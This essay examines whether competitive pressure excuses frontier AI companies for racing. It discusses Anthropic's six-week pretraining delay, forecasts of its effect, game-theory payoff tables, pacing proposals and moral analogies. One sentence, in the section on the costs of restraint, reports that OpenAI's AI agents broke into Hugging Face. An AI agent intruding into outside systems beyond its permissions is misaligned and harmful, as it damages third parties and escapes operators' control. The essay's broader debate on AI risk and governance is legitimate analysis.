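Others on that side of the debate argued that important advances in AI have often come from a few people whose approach was unpopular until it worked. If Alec Radford had not pursued GPT, the line of models that led to ChatGPT, somebody else might have taken much longer to do it. Many researchers had tinkered with training models to reason step by step, but the rest of the industry put serious money into it only after OpenAI's release of its o1 model showed how well it worked. One participant guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, AI that matches human abilities might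 arrive five to ten years later.

These examples are better evidence about inventing a method than about copying one. If OpenAI had closed the day after it released o1, its rivals would still have known that the method worked. A leading company therefore withholds more from its rivals if it stops before demonstrating something new. A company six months behind the leader might need much longer than six months to reach the same point alone, because it keeps up partly by copying. RogerDearnaley suspected that Chinese companies had started to fall behind after Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to train other models on their models' output.

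The part about a few gifted people may also be going out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. As AI does more of the research, progress should depend less on whether one scientist resigns and more on whether a company uses its strongest model for research.

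Some evidence suggests that staff at rival companies would be receptive. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. But the signatories described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone. An employee can sign that statement and continue working at the same company.

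The plan Karnofsky described, in which Anthropic makes its rivals compete on responsibility, works only if those rivals pay attention to what Anthropic does. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they almost always become much more interested in a responsible practice after a few recruits turn them down and tell them that the practice won them over. If he is right, it would be strange for the same companies to take no notice if Anthropic stopped altogether.

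He could reply that rivals copy whatever helps them hire, and closing down doesn't. A company that has closed also can't set further examples. Those are good reasons to expect rivals to react less to a closure, but not to expect no reaction. Influence can also do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

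### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had on its own delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. No safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading American companies are in the race.

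The delay would probably push back the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The number is so small mainly because the forecasters assume Anthropic's research continues. While the training run is delayed, researchers can use existing models to look for better methods, then apply what they find when the run starts in January. The forecasters also expect AI to do more and more of the research. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down much. On that view, the speed of research matters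 more than when a single training run starts.

A shorter pause can have more effect if it interrupts the research. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI was automating AI research, the waits would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait would apply to every new model, whereas the training delay happens only once.

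Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the low end of what Amodei proposes for the whole industry. They explain that even the 60-day wait would cause a delay of only about four months because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

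All these figures concern timing. Anthropic said it delayed to improve security and alignment, and if it improved either, its next model could be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. That would be like a company in the five-company example reducing its own 5% risk without leaving the race. The figure of two to three days doesn't measure that benefit or show whether a rival was impressed enough to slow down too. It also depends on the forecasters being roughly right about how much AI speeds up research. METR, whose estimate they rely on, would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

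Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because six weeks is a long time for a company to postpone its next product, though it gives the world roughly two or three more days before the danger arrives. The delay weakens any claim that competition leaves a company no room to slow down, since Anthropic did so and kept competing. But it gives some support to people who doubt that one company can achieve much alone, at least with such a limited pause.

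Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, answered that faking such a public promise would be so egregious that somebody inside the company would expose it. That is a reason to trust the announcement, but outsiders would need to see how Anthropic used its computers to be sure.

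In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published two days after the essay, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a plan from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI for developers to accept common limits on pretraining. The plan doesn't show a rival following Anthropic's example, because Pachocki had already called for slowing down in September, and proposing common limits is different from deciding to stop alone.

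The delay also doesn't show whether anyone would replace a company that left for good. Anthropic kept its researchers at work and said when training would start again, so it left no gap for a rival to fill. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research itself, as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as slowly as possible without losing. Such a pause would better test how rivals react, because it would delay research by far more than two or three days and would come with an offer rivals could accept.

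## Checking whether the game forces the players

A company can be right that its rivals will keep building and still be free to stop. To show that it has no real choice, it has to show that racing is the only sensible response to its incentives. People usually argue this by calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the phrase to describe a situation where everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each stands to gain and lose, and fairly small changes to those gains and losses produce a different game.

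### Three versions of the race

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, can each pause or race. Points stand for everything their leaders care about, such as profit, influence and staying alive. Each pair of figures lists Alder's points first.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Alder therefore does better by racing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

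These figures leave out the danger, even though the companies say their product might kill everybody. Suppose that if either company races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 20 points from each, whoever caused it. Each company then loses an average of 2 points in every case except a joint pause.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Alder races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

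Now if Birch pauses, Alder gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing. If Birch races, Alder still does better to race, because it loses 1 point instead of 2. So Alder's best policy is to do whatever Birch does. This kind of game is called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to chase a hare. Two companies in a stag hunt may still race, but only because they don't trust each other. If each were sure the other had paused, neither would want to start again.

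Finally, suppose two racers are more dangerous than one, because they hurry each other and either could cause a disaster. The chance of disaster rises to 20% when both race, which lowers each one's expected payoff by 4 points instead of 2.

| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **Alder races** | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

If Birch races, Alder now loses 2 points by pausing and 3 by racing too. Pausing is best for Alder whatever Birch does, although Alder is still in danger if Birch races.

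Leaving the danger aside, racing earns Alder one extra point whatever Birch does. The versions of the game differ in how much danger Alder adds by racing. If Birch has paused, Alder would create all of the danger, but if Birch is already racing, Alder has to count only the increase. A company that thinks the world faces the same risk with one racer or five will therefore feel forced to join a race already under way, while one that thinks each new racer increases the risk may have a selfish reason to stay out.

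### The case against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' description fits a stag hunt as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games the company that pauses alone gets the worst result. The two differ only in what a company would do if its rival had really stopped. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described pressure not to slow down alone, which doesn't answer that question either.

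Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people often debate the risks of AI, have worked out when the answer changes. Let *p* be the chance that AI far beyond human ability turns out disastrously, *W* the value of winning the race safely and *D* the size of the loss in a disaster, and count a joint pause as zero. A company whose rival has stopped gains by racing only if

(1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*,

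which means that *p* must be less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, racing pays at any risk below 50%. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, racing pays only below 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, only below 1%. At higher risks the game is a stag hunt. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own figures they are in a prisoner's dilemma only if they think human extinction is less than about nine times as bad as winning is good.

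The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. A company can lose only if somebody else is racing, so the fear of losing gives it no reason to race against a rival that has stopped. That fear still matters a great deal when nobody can tell whether the rival has stopped.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, raises a simpler objection on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. People may be racing even though racing is not in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing ferociously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Playing chess is a bad way to win anything there. She argues that this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great harm on others. They also use it as a reason not to negotiate, since they assume that rivals with so much to win will never stop.

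Grace also compares AI competition to a Trojan horse race, in which several cities race to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities haul theirs in is a poor reason to want the biggest one in your own town square.

She has shown that the companies' behaviour is weak evidence about their incentives, but not that racing is a mistake. The companies might reply that they have already built several AI systems and made a lot of money. But those systems were less capable than the kind they fear, so the money is weak evidence of what the next one will bring.

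### Players who see different figures

A company that thinks the risk is small can be in a real prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster would take away 20 points, Alder does better by racing while Birch pauses whenever the chance of disaster is below 5%. If Alder puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss is only 0.4 points, and racing alone gives it 3.6 points, compared with 3 for a joint pause. But a company in this position doesn't think its work is very dangerous, so it can't also tell the public that the work has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

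A careful company can argue that its rival is in that position. If Birch sees little danger, it will race whatever Alder does, and Alder's best reply in the stag hunt is to race too. This is the best defence careful companies can draw from game theory, and it fits Karnofsky's view that many people building AI don't believe in the risks. The defence works only if Alder's own racing adds little danger. It also gives Alder a strong reason to want a law that would stop Birch.

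The fear that a hostile state will win has a similar effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement between the United States and China would be very unstable, because either could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. Others add that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, which gives its enemy time to respond, but building AI far beyond human ability may be the same act as using it. If the other side builds it in secret and keeps it under control, nobody can catch up afterwards.

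In the stag hunt above, Alder should pause if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do so. Now suppose Birch is a hostile state, and Alder would lose another 8 points by falling behind it. Alder then loses 10 points if it pauses alone. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, Alder loses 5 points on average instead of 1. The game is still a stag hunt, but Alder should now pause only if it has enough evidence to be more than 83% sure that Birch will too.

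So people who fear China have good reason to care about inspections. When Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in June 2026, it wanted AI developers to be able to check that foreign rivals had stopped or slowed. It was concerned that a "bad actor" might use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that let outsiders verify a slowdown, and that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms.

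Fear of a hostile state can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma if it makes winning seem far more valuable. Someone who thinks a permanent lead over a dictatorship would be nearly as good as extinction would be bad should race even if the rival has paused, at any risk of extinction up to almost 50%. This assumes that winning brings permanent dominance, which is doubtful. Racing would also impose a large risk of death on many people who might prefer a draw, including those in the hostile state.

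### What restraint has cost so far

All these points are invented, but companies have sometimes refused business or stopped work, and the results give some idea of how much a company actually loses by doing so. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

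OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. The episode is good evidence for the replacement excuse, because a rival took the contract almost immediately. But it's weaker evidence that refusing was ruinous, because Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute.

That summer, American export controls forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* still called the company's position arguably the strongest of any AI developer in the world. Altman said that OpenAI had paused model training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then delayed a training run by six weeks in the autumn. All four companies or their leaders describe the competition as intense, yet two of them have paused training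 or taken models offline for weeks and remained at the front. A year's pause could turn out differently, since investors and customers may not wait that long.

### Who made the game

Competition is a weaker excuse for companies that helped create it. OpenAI and then Anthropic began as alternatives to an existing company, and each gave the others another rival. Tegmark went further in March 2026, when he told Axios, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He said that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

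In the same year, Tegmark told the Canadian committee that he didn't blame the companies. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks each company is now responding to its incentives much as anyone would, but the companies are together responsible for those incentives. Similarly, a driver stuck in a traffic jam can't do much about it, but has less reason to complain after campaigning against the new railway.

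Tegmark was commenting on Anthropic's decision the week before to drop its promise to pause. The old policy sorted models into levels of dangerous capability. GovAI explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. The new policy replaced what Semafor called a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses.

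Anthropic defended the change with the lesser-evil argument. In a Time magazine interview that Futurism quotes, Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Both defences concern pausing while rivals race, which is a bad move in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Neither covers what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped. The new policy still includes a promise to delay dangerous work, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This condition makes some sense, since a company that is well ahead can slow down without losing its place. But Amodei himself estimates that the leading American companies are close together, so the promise may seldom apply.

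The old promise had a way out too. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, though he grants that people could easily have thought the policy more binding. A conditional promise like this is quite a good move in a stag hunt, because it lets a company tell its rivals that it will show restraint if they do. It would have been a better move if Anthropic had said exactly what the others had to do for the promise to stand.

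Other companies retreated as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report in which reviewers for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause near certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts." They are not neutral, since the institute campaigns against the race and Krueger was on the panel, but they gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company, a C+. Each of the four can now truthfully say that its rivals have made no firm promise to stop, but by retreating from its own commitments, each helped make that true for the other three.

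### "Stop all of us, including me"

In all three versions of the race, both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so a company that says the game has trapped it should be glad if somebody ended the game. Some critics argue that anyone who sincerely pleads competition should say publicly, "Stop all of us, including me," and work for rules that bind everyone. They think the public statement matters because a politician who hears someone warn that AI might kill everyone, but never hears them ask to be stopped, may conclude that they don't mean it.

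Safety researchers at the companies have raised a practical objection. An employee who keeps repeating this line in interviews may lose permission to give them. Worse, senior managers may come to see safety staff as troublemakers and listen to them less when making important decisions. Those are fair reasons for a junior researcher to make the case inside the company instead, but they don't apply to a chief executive.

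The test also needs adjusting for people who want AI to advance more slowly but not to stop. Their version would be "slow all of us, including me." They can blame competition only for the difference between their current speed and the speed they would choose for everybody, and they have to defend that chosen speed on its merits.

#### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei made such a statement in September 2026. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, and he proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to make its rivals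 do the same, but the other two steps depended on other companies and governments.

He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training." In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable." Only "infeasible" is about competition. He called it undesirable partly because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks people can build it safely, and he said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. These may be good reasons, but they would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. They are also hard to reconcile with the company's proposal in June for a coordinated pause, unless it meant the pause only as an option for later.

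Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now, but he thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. If he already thought so in 2023, he didn't want a general pause then, and competition was not what prevented him from having one.

He does better on binding rules. His November essay outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and pace progress at the frontier. As a chief executive asking for a legal speed limit on his own company, he passes most of the adjusted test, at least on paper.

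In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first. He argued in September that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said later that month that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Karpf doubted that embedded evaluators would restrain anybody. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose enormous fines. Karpf added that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

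Karpf is right that a company can benefit from the rules it asks for. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slowdown appeals most to the company in the lead. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule. Amodei's plan also answers part of Karpf's complaint, because it asks governments to require evaluators at every company.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, accuses Altman and Amodei of talking as if they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that somebody else should prevent. That would be fair to say of a chief executive who warns of disaster and proposes nothing, but it fits Amodei less well, since he made proposals and acted on one of them. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both quickly endorsed the idea of pacing, but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them'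 says JD Vance* raised the more awkward point that neither they nor Amodei had named a model that would arrive later because of it. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a partial answer.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of rival American companies met at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

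The meeting gave companies that say they would slow down if the others did about as good a chance to agree on it as they could hope for. But Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord is voluntary, and its only mention of future laws or regulations is vague. Audits won't slow any company down without an agreement to slow, but they could still be useful, because companies in a stag hunt need some way to check on each other before they stop.

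Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility." The companies don't deserve all the blame for the accord's weakness, because the president who hosted them wanted faster progress and had promised not to stifle it. The public record doesn't show how hard any of the companies pressed for more.

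#### What they ask governments for

Tegmark's charge that the companies stalled regulation fits some companies better than others. Axios judged that no AI company had pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic. It backed state laws on AI and proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Yet when the White House warned of a security flaw that summer, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the export controls followed. A company may sincerely want a regulator and also believe the regulator has made a mistake, but an effective regulator must be able to act even when the company disagrees.

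Google and OpenAI signed an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign. The letter did not oppose every kind of regulation, and open models have respectable arguments in their favor, such as lower cost and wider scrutiny. But nobody can recall a model once it is public. If the companies believe that competition forces them to take dangerous risks, it is strange for them to campaign against limits on the rivals they would find hardest to control. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to sign, since it sells access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI sell such access too. Amodei insisted that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models.

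The companies do face one real legal difficulty. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make certain agreements with each other, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. This helps explain why Amodei said some kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." With or without an exemption, antitrust law does not stop a company from asking Congress to slow the whole industry, including itself.

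### Competition as a reason for rules

Companies and politicians also argue against regulation by saying that, in a competitive market, rules would only hand the lead to somebody else. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, replies that "somebody else will do it" is almost the textbook reason for having collective rules. A law that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, as with the filters on Alexander's fish farms. She adds that markets always work inside some set of rules, so competition is not a force of nature.

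In the figures for Alder and Birch, a fine of 2 points for racing would end the prisoner's dilemma. A company that raced would then get 2 points instead of 4 if its rival paused, and −1 instead of 1 if its rival also raced, so each company would do better to pause whatever the other did. Neither would have to trust the other, though both would have to expect the government to collect the fine.

This argument shows that competition is not a good reason to oppose rules that cover all the competitors. It does not show that a company is to blame for racing before such rules exist, and a company that campaigns for them can keep racing in the meantime without contradicting itself. But a company that campaigns against them can't reasonably use their absence as an excuse, because it is helping to prevent them.

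American law can bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not a laboratory in China, so for foreign rivals the argument supports a treaty or other pressure, such as control of the chip supply. The argument also assumes that governments can act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If he is right about their speed, companies that want binding rules need to ask for them long before they think the danger has arrived.

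## Testing the excuse on a stadium shooting and a burglary

Suppose a rival is certain to take the company's place at once and would be just as dangerous, and nobody else would react. Even then, the company needs the moral principle that nobody is to blame for doing what would have happened without them. One way to test that principle is to apply the same excuse to a different act and see whether it still persuades.

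The excuse sometimes works for a small wrong. A student who ignores a sign and cuts across a college lawn can say that two hundred others will cross it today, so the grass will be ruined either way. Most people would excuse the student. But the principle is supposed to cover every act, so one case where the harm would happen anyway and the excuse still fails is enough to refute it. A defender can then narrow the principle, perhaps to trivial harms, but has to show that it still covers building dangerous AI.

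Analogies can mislead because people may be reacting to something other than the excuse. A mass murderer, for example, horrifies people whatever excuse he gives. It helps to change one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

### The gunman and the burglar

A gunman fires into a packed stadium and kills twenty people. At his trial he says that other gunmen were on their way, and the police confirm that two men with the same kind of rifle and the same plan were on the stairs behind him. They ran off when they heard the shots. If he had stayed at home, the same twenty people would have died a minute later.

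Hardly anyone would think the shooter innocent, even though he has better evidence than any AI company that someone else would have done the same in his place. So even the certainty of being replaced does not excuse grave harm, at least when the killing is deliberate. If it did, either of the men on the stairs could have fired first and used the same excuse, and nobody would be to blame for the twenty deaths.

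Knowing about the other gunmen makes the gunman look worse, because he could have called the police. Krueger said in the Canadian hearing (transcript on openparliament.ca) that the people building AI are desperate for something to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anything can. He thinks they are mistaken. A gunman who wrongly believed that the police would never come should still have called them.

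In the other case, a burglar notices an unlocked window, climbs in and takes a laptop. He says that the next passer-by would have done the same. His claim is weaker than the gunman's, because most people who notice an unlocked window walk on. AI companies have better evidence than the burglar does, because they can see their rivals building AI. But if the street really is full of thieves, the burglar can also point to the owner's carelessness, which has no counterpart in the stadium case.

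The owner was foolish, and the insurer may refuse to pay. But the burglar is no less guilty, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. Someone else's failure to prevent a wrong does not excuse the person who takes advantage of it.

A missing AI law is like the unlocked window in the burglary. *The Other AIs* (Houser, 2026) noted in late September that a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Washington. If Congress should have passed the bill, Congress is at fault, but so is a company that acts recklessly in the meantime.

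The comparison is weak in one respect, because burglary is a crime even when the window is open, while training a powerful AI model is generally legal. A company can more reasonably claim permission if legislators decided to allow the training than if they neglected the issue. Still, Congress can't give permission on behalf of people in Nigeria or Japan, who would die in the same catastrophe.

The burglar would have even less of an excuse if he had persuaded the owner not to fit a lock. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a 2025 LessWrong thread, Samin accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation, including a legal requirement for safety policies like its own. Part of the evidence was a private meeting, but nobody in the thread disclosed its details. Axios later judged that no AI company had pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic, so the accusation is far from settled. If it is true,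 Anthropic can't cite the absence of that law in its defence.

### Changing one detail at a time

AI development differs from both crimes in several ways.

| | Gunman | Burglar | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would someone else do it? | Certainly | Certainly, if the street is full of thieves | Probably |
| How likely is the harm? | Certain | Certain | Uncertain, but 10% or more in many estimates |
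| How bad is it? | Twenty deaths | A stolen laptop | Possibly everyone's death |
| Does the agent want the harm? | Yes | He wants the laptop | Almost never |
| Does the agent think the act is safe? | No | No | Some do, but several leaders don't |
| Would the agent suffer too? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the victims gain anything? | No | No | Possibly a great deal |
| Would the replacement do worse? | No | No | Disputed |
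| Is the act illegal? | Yes | Yes | Generally not |

Several of these differences make the company's conduct less bad than the gunman's. But the competition excuse is about rivals, so a difference helps the excuse only if the difference makes rivals matter more to whether the company is to blame.

If the gunman's rifle had only a one-in-ten chance of firing, he would be less guilty, but pulling the trigger would still be a serious wrong, and the men on the stairs would excuse it no more than before. Some risks are small enough to be acceptable, such as the risk of killing a pedestrian while driving to the stadium.

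The risk from AI does not look that small. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If extinction alone had a 10% chance, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths among people now alive, so a company can't excuse itself by saying the harm is only a risk.

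A company might say instead that most of the risk comes from other companies. One critic in Samin's thread paraphrased this defence as "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low". A gunman who fired one bullet while nineteen others each fired one could say the same. The critic also predicted that the public would riot on hearing the defence, and someone else asked whether people had rioted against the creators of nuclear weapons, but whether people riot is poor evidence of who is right.

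Intention makes more difference to how people judge the act. Suppose the man in the stadium wishes nobody harm but wants to win a prize for hitting a target above the far stand, and he knows that a stray bullet may kill a spectator. Most people would blame him less than a murderer, but they would not think it acceptable for him to shoot over the crowd just because two other men also wanted the prize.

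Most AI developers are much more like this man than like the original gunman. The exceptions are people who would welcome AI taking humanity's place, and Krueger said he had found some in the industry. Even the AI need not want to hurt anyone. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. He did not expect AI to "actively hate humans", but he thought it would be too powerful.

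A sincere belief that the act is safe can be a complete excuse. Suppose the gunman is a film actor, and the person in charge of the weapons has told him the rifle holds blanks. If he had good reason to believe it, he is blameless. But he would be just as blameless if there were nobody on the stairs to replace him, so his excuse doesn't depend on replacement.

An AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible may have an excuse of this kind, depending on how carefully they have looked into it. An actor who has heard that one cartridge in ten is live should check the rifle before he fires, and staff at the leading companies have heard similar warnings about AI from their own colleagues. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger as writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Anyone who believes that can't excuse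 themselves by saying they thought the work was safe.

AI developers would also die in the disaster they fear, unlike the gunman. Someone in Samin's thread asked why the leaders of these companies would want to make an extra dollar if AI killed them along with everyone else. That is a good reason to think they don't intend a disaster. But a coach driver who chooses to race a rival down a mountain road for a bonus also risks his own life, and he is still to blame for risking his passengers' lives.

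Houser writes that one industry leader, who now wants to slow down, had "pursued this technology as though driving the bus from *Speed*." In that film, a bomb will explode if the bus slows down, so driving fast is best for the passengers. An AI company could use the same defense only if slowing down would put everyone in more danger. This lesser-evil argument doesn't depend on whether the driver is on the bus.

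#### When the victims might benefit

The gunman offers the crowd nothing, but AI might bring the public new medicines and other benefits. Suppose instead that he fires darts containing a drug that protects nine people in ten from cancer and kills the tenth. This is no longer simply an attack, and a dying patient might volunteer for it. But most people would still object to his firing the darts at a crowd that hadn't agreed.

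How much risk the benefits could justify depends partly on whose interests count. Somewhat under 1% of the world's population dies each year. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects advanced AI to end ageing and disease, might therefore reject a year's delay unless it cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. A critic points out that if humanity accepted a 1% risk every year, it would have about a 63% chance of going extinct within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One reply is that there would be no reason to take the risk again once AI had brought the cures. But anyone who also cares about future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss, and should accept much less risk for the sake of speed.

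The benefits don't help the replacement excuse, though. If a rival would have built the same AI at the same time, it would also have produced the same medicines, so a company that subtracts the harm because somebody else would have caused it has to subtract the good too. It can claim credit for the benefits if it also accepts responsibility for the dangers.

### The tobacco worker

Selling cigarettes is closer to building AI than shooting people is. The seller knows that the product kills but doesn't want anyone to die, the trade is legal, and the customers get something they enjoy. If one shop stopped selling cigarettes, other shops would also replace nearly all of the lost sales, since smokers could buy them down the road.

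People judge tobacco workers much less harshly than gunmen. Few would blame a supermarket cashier for selling a packet of cigarettes, partly because any other cashier would have sold it. People tend to blame tobacco executives more, although somebody else would take an executive's job too. An executive has more influence over what the company does and can more easily afford to leave. By that standard, the founder of an AI company has less of an excuse than most of its employees.

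An Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable argued in an online discussion that working at an AI company reflects less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company. The employee granted that AI could do much more damage but said most people in the industry don't believe their work will cause it. A critic replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The critic argued that AI workers feel morally superior only because the public has had decades to turn against cigarettes.

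The employee was mostly judging people's characters, which depend on what they believe, while the critic was mostly comparing harms. By the critic's numbers, 8 billion deaths would equal a thousand years of tobacco deaths at the current rate, so even a one-in-ten chance of them equals a hundred years' worth in expectation. Tobacco also mostly kills people who chose to smoke, though many are addicted, while AI could kill people who had never used it.

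The employee believed that working at Anthropic made extinction less likely, but put the chance that this was "a horrible mistake" at around 25%. Being 75% confident isn't enough to make the job a good bet, because the size of the possible harm also matters. If the work would raise the risk of extinction more than three times as much when the belief is wrong as it would lower it when the belief is right, it does more harm than good on average.

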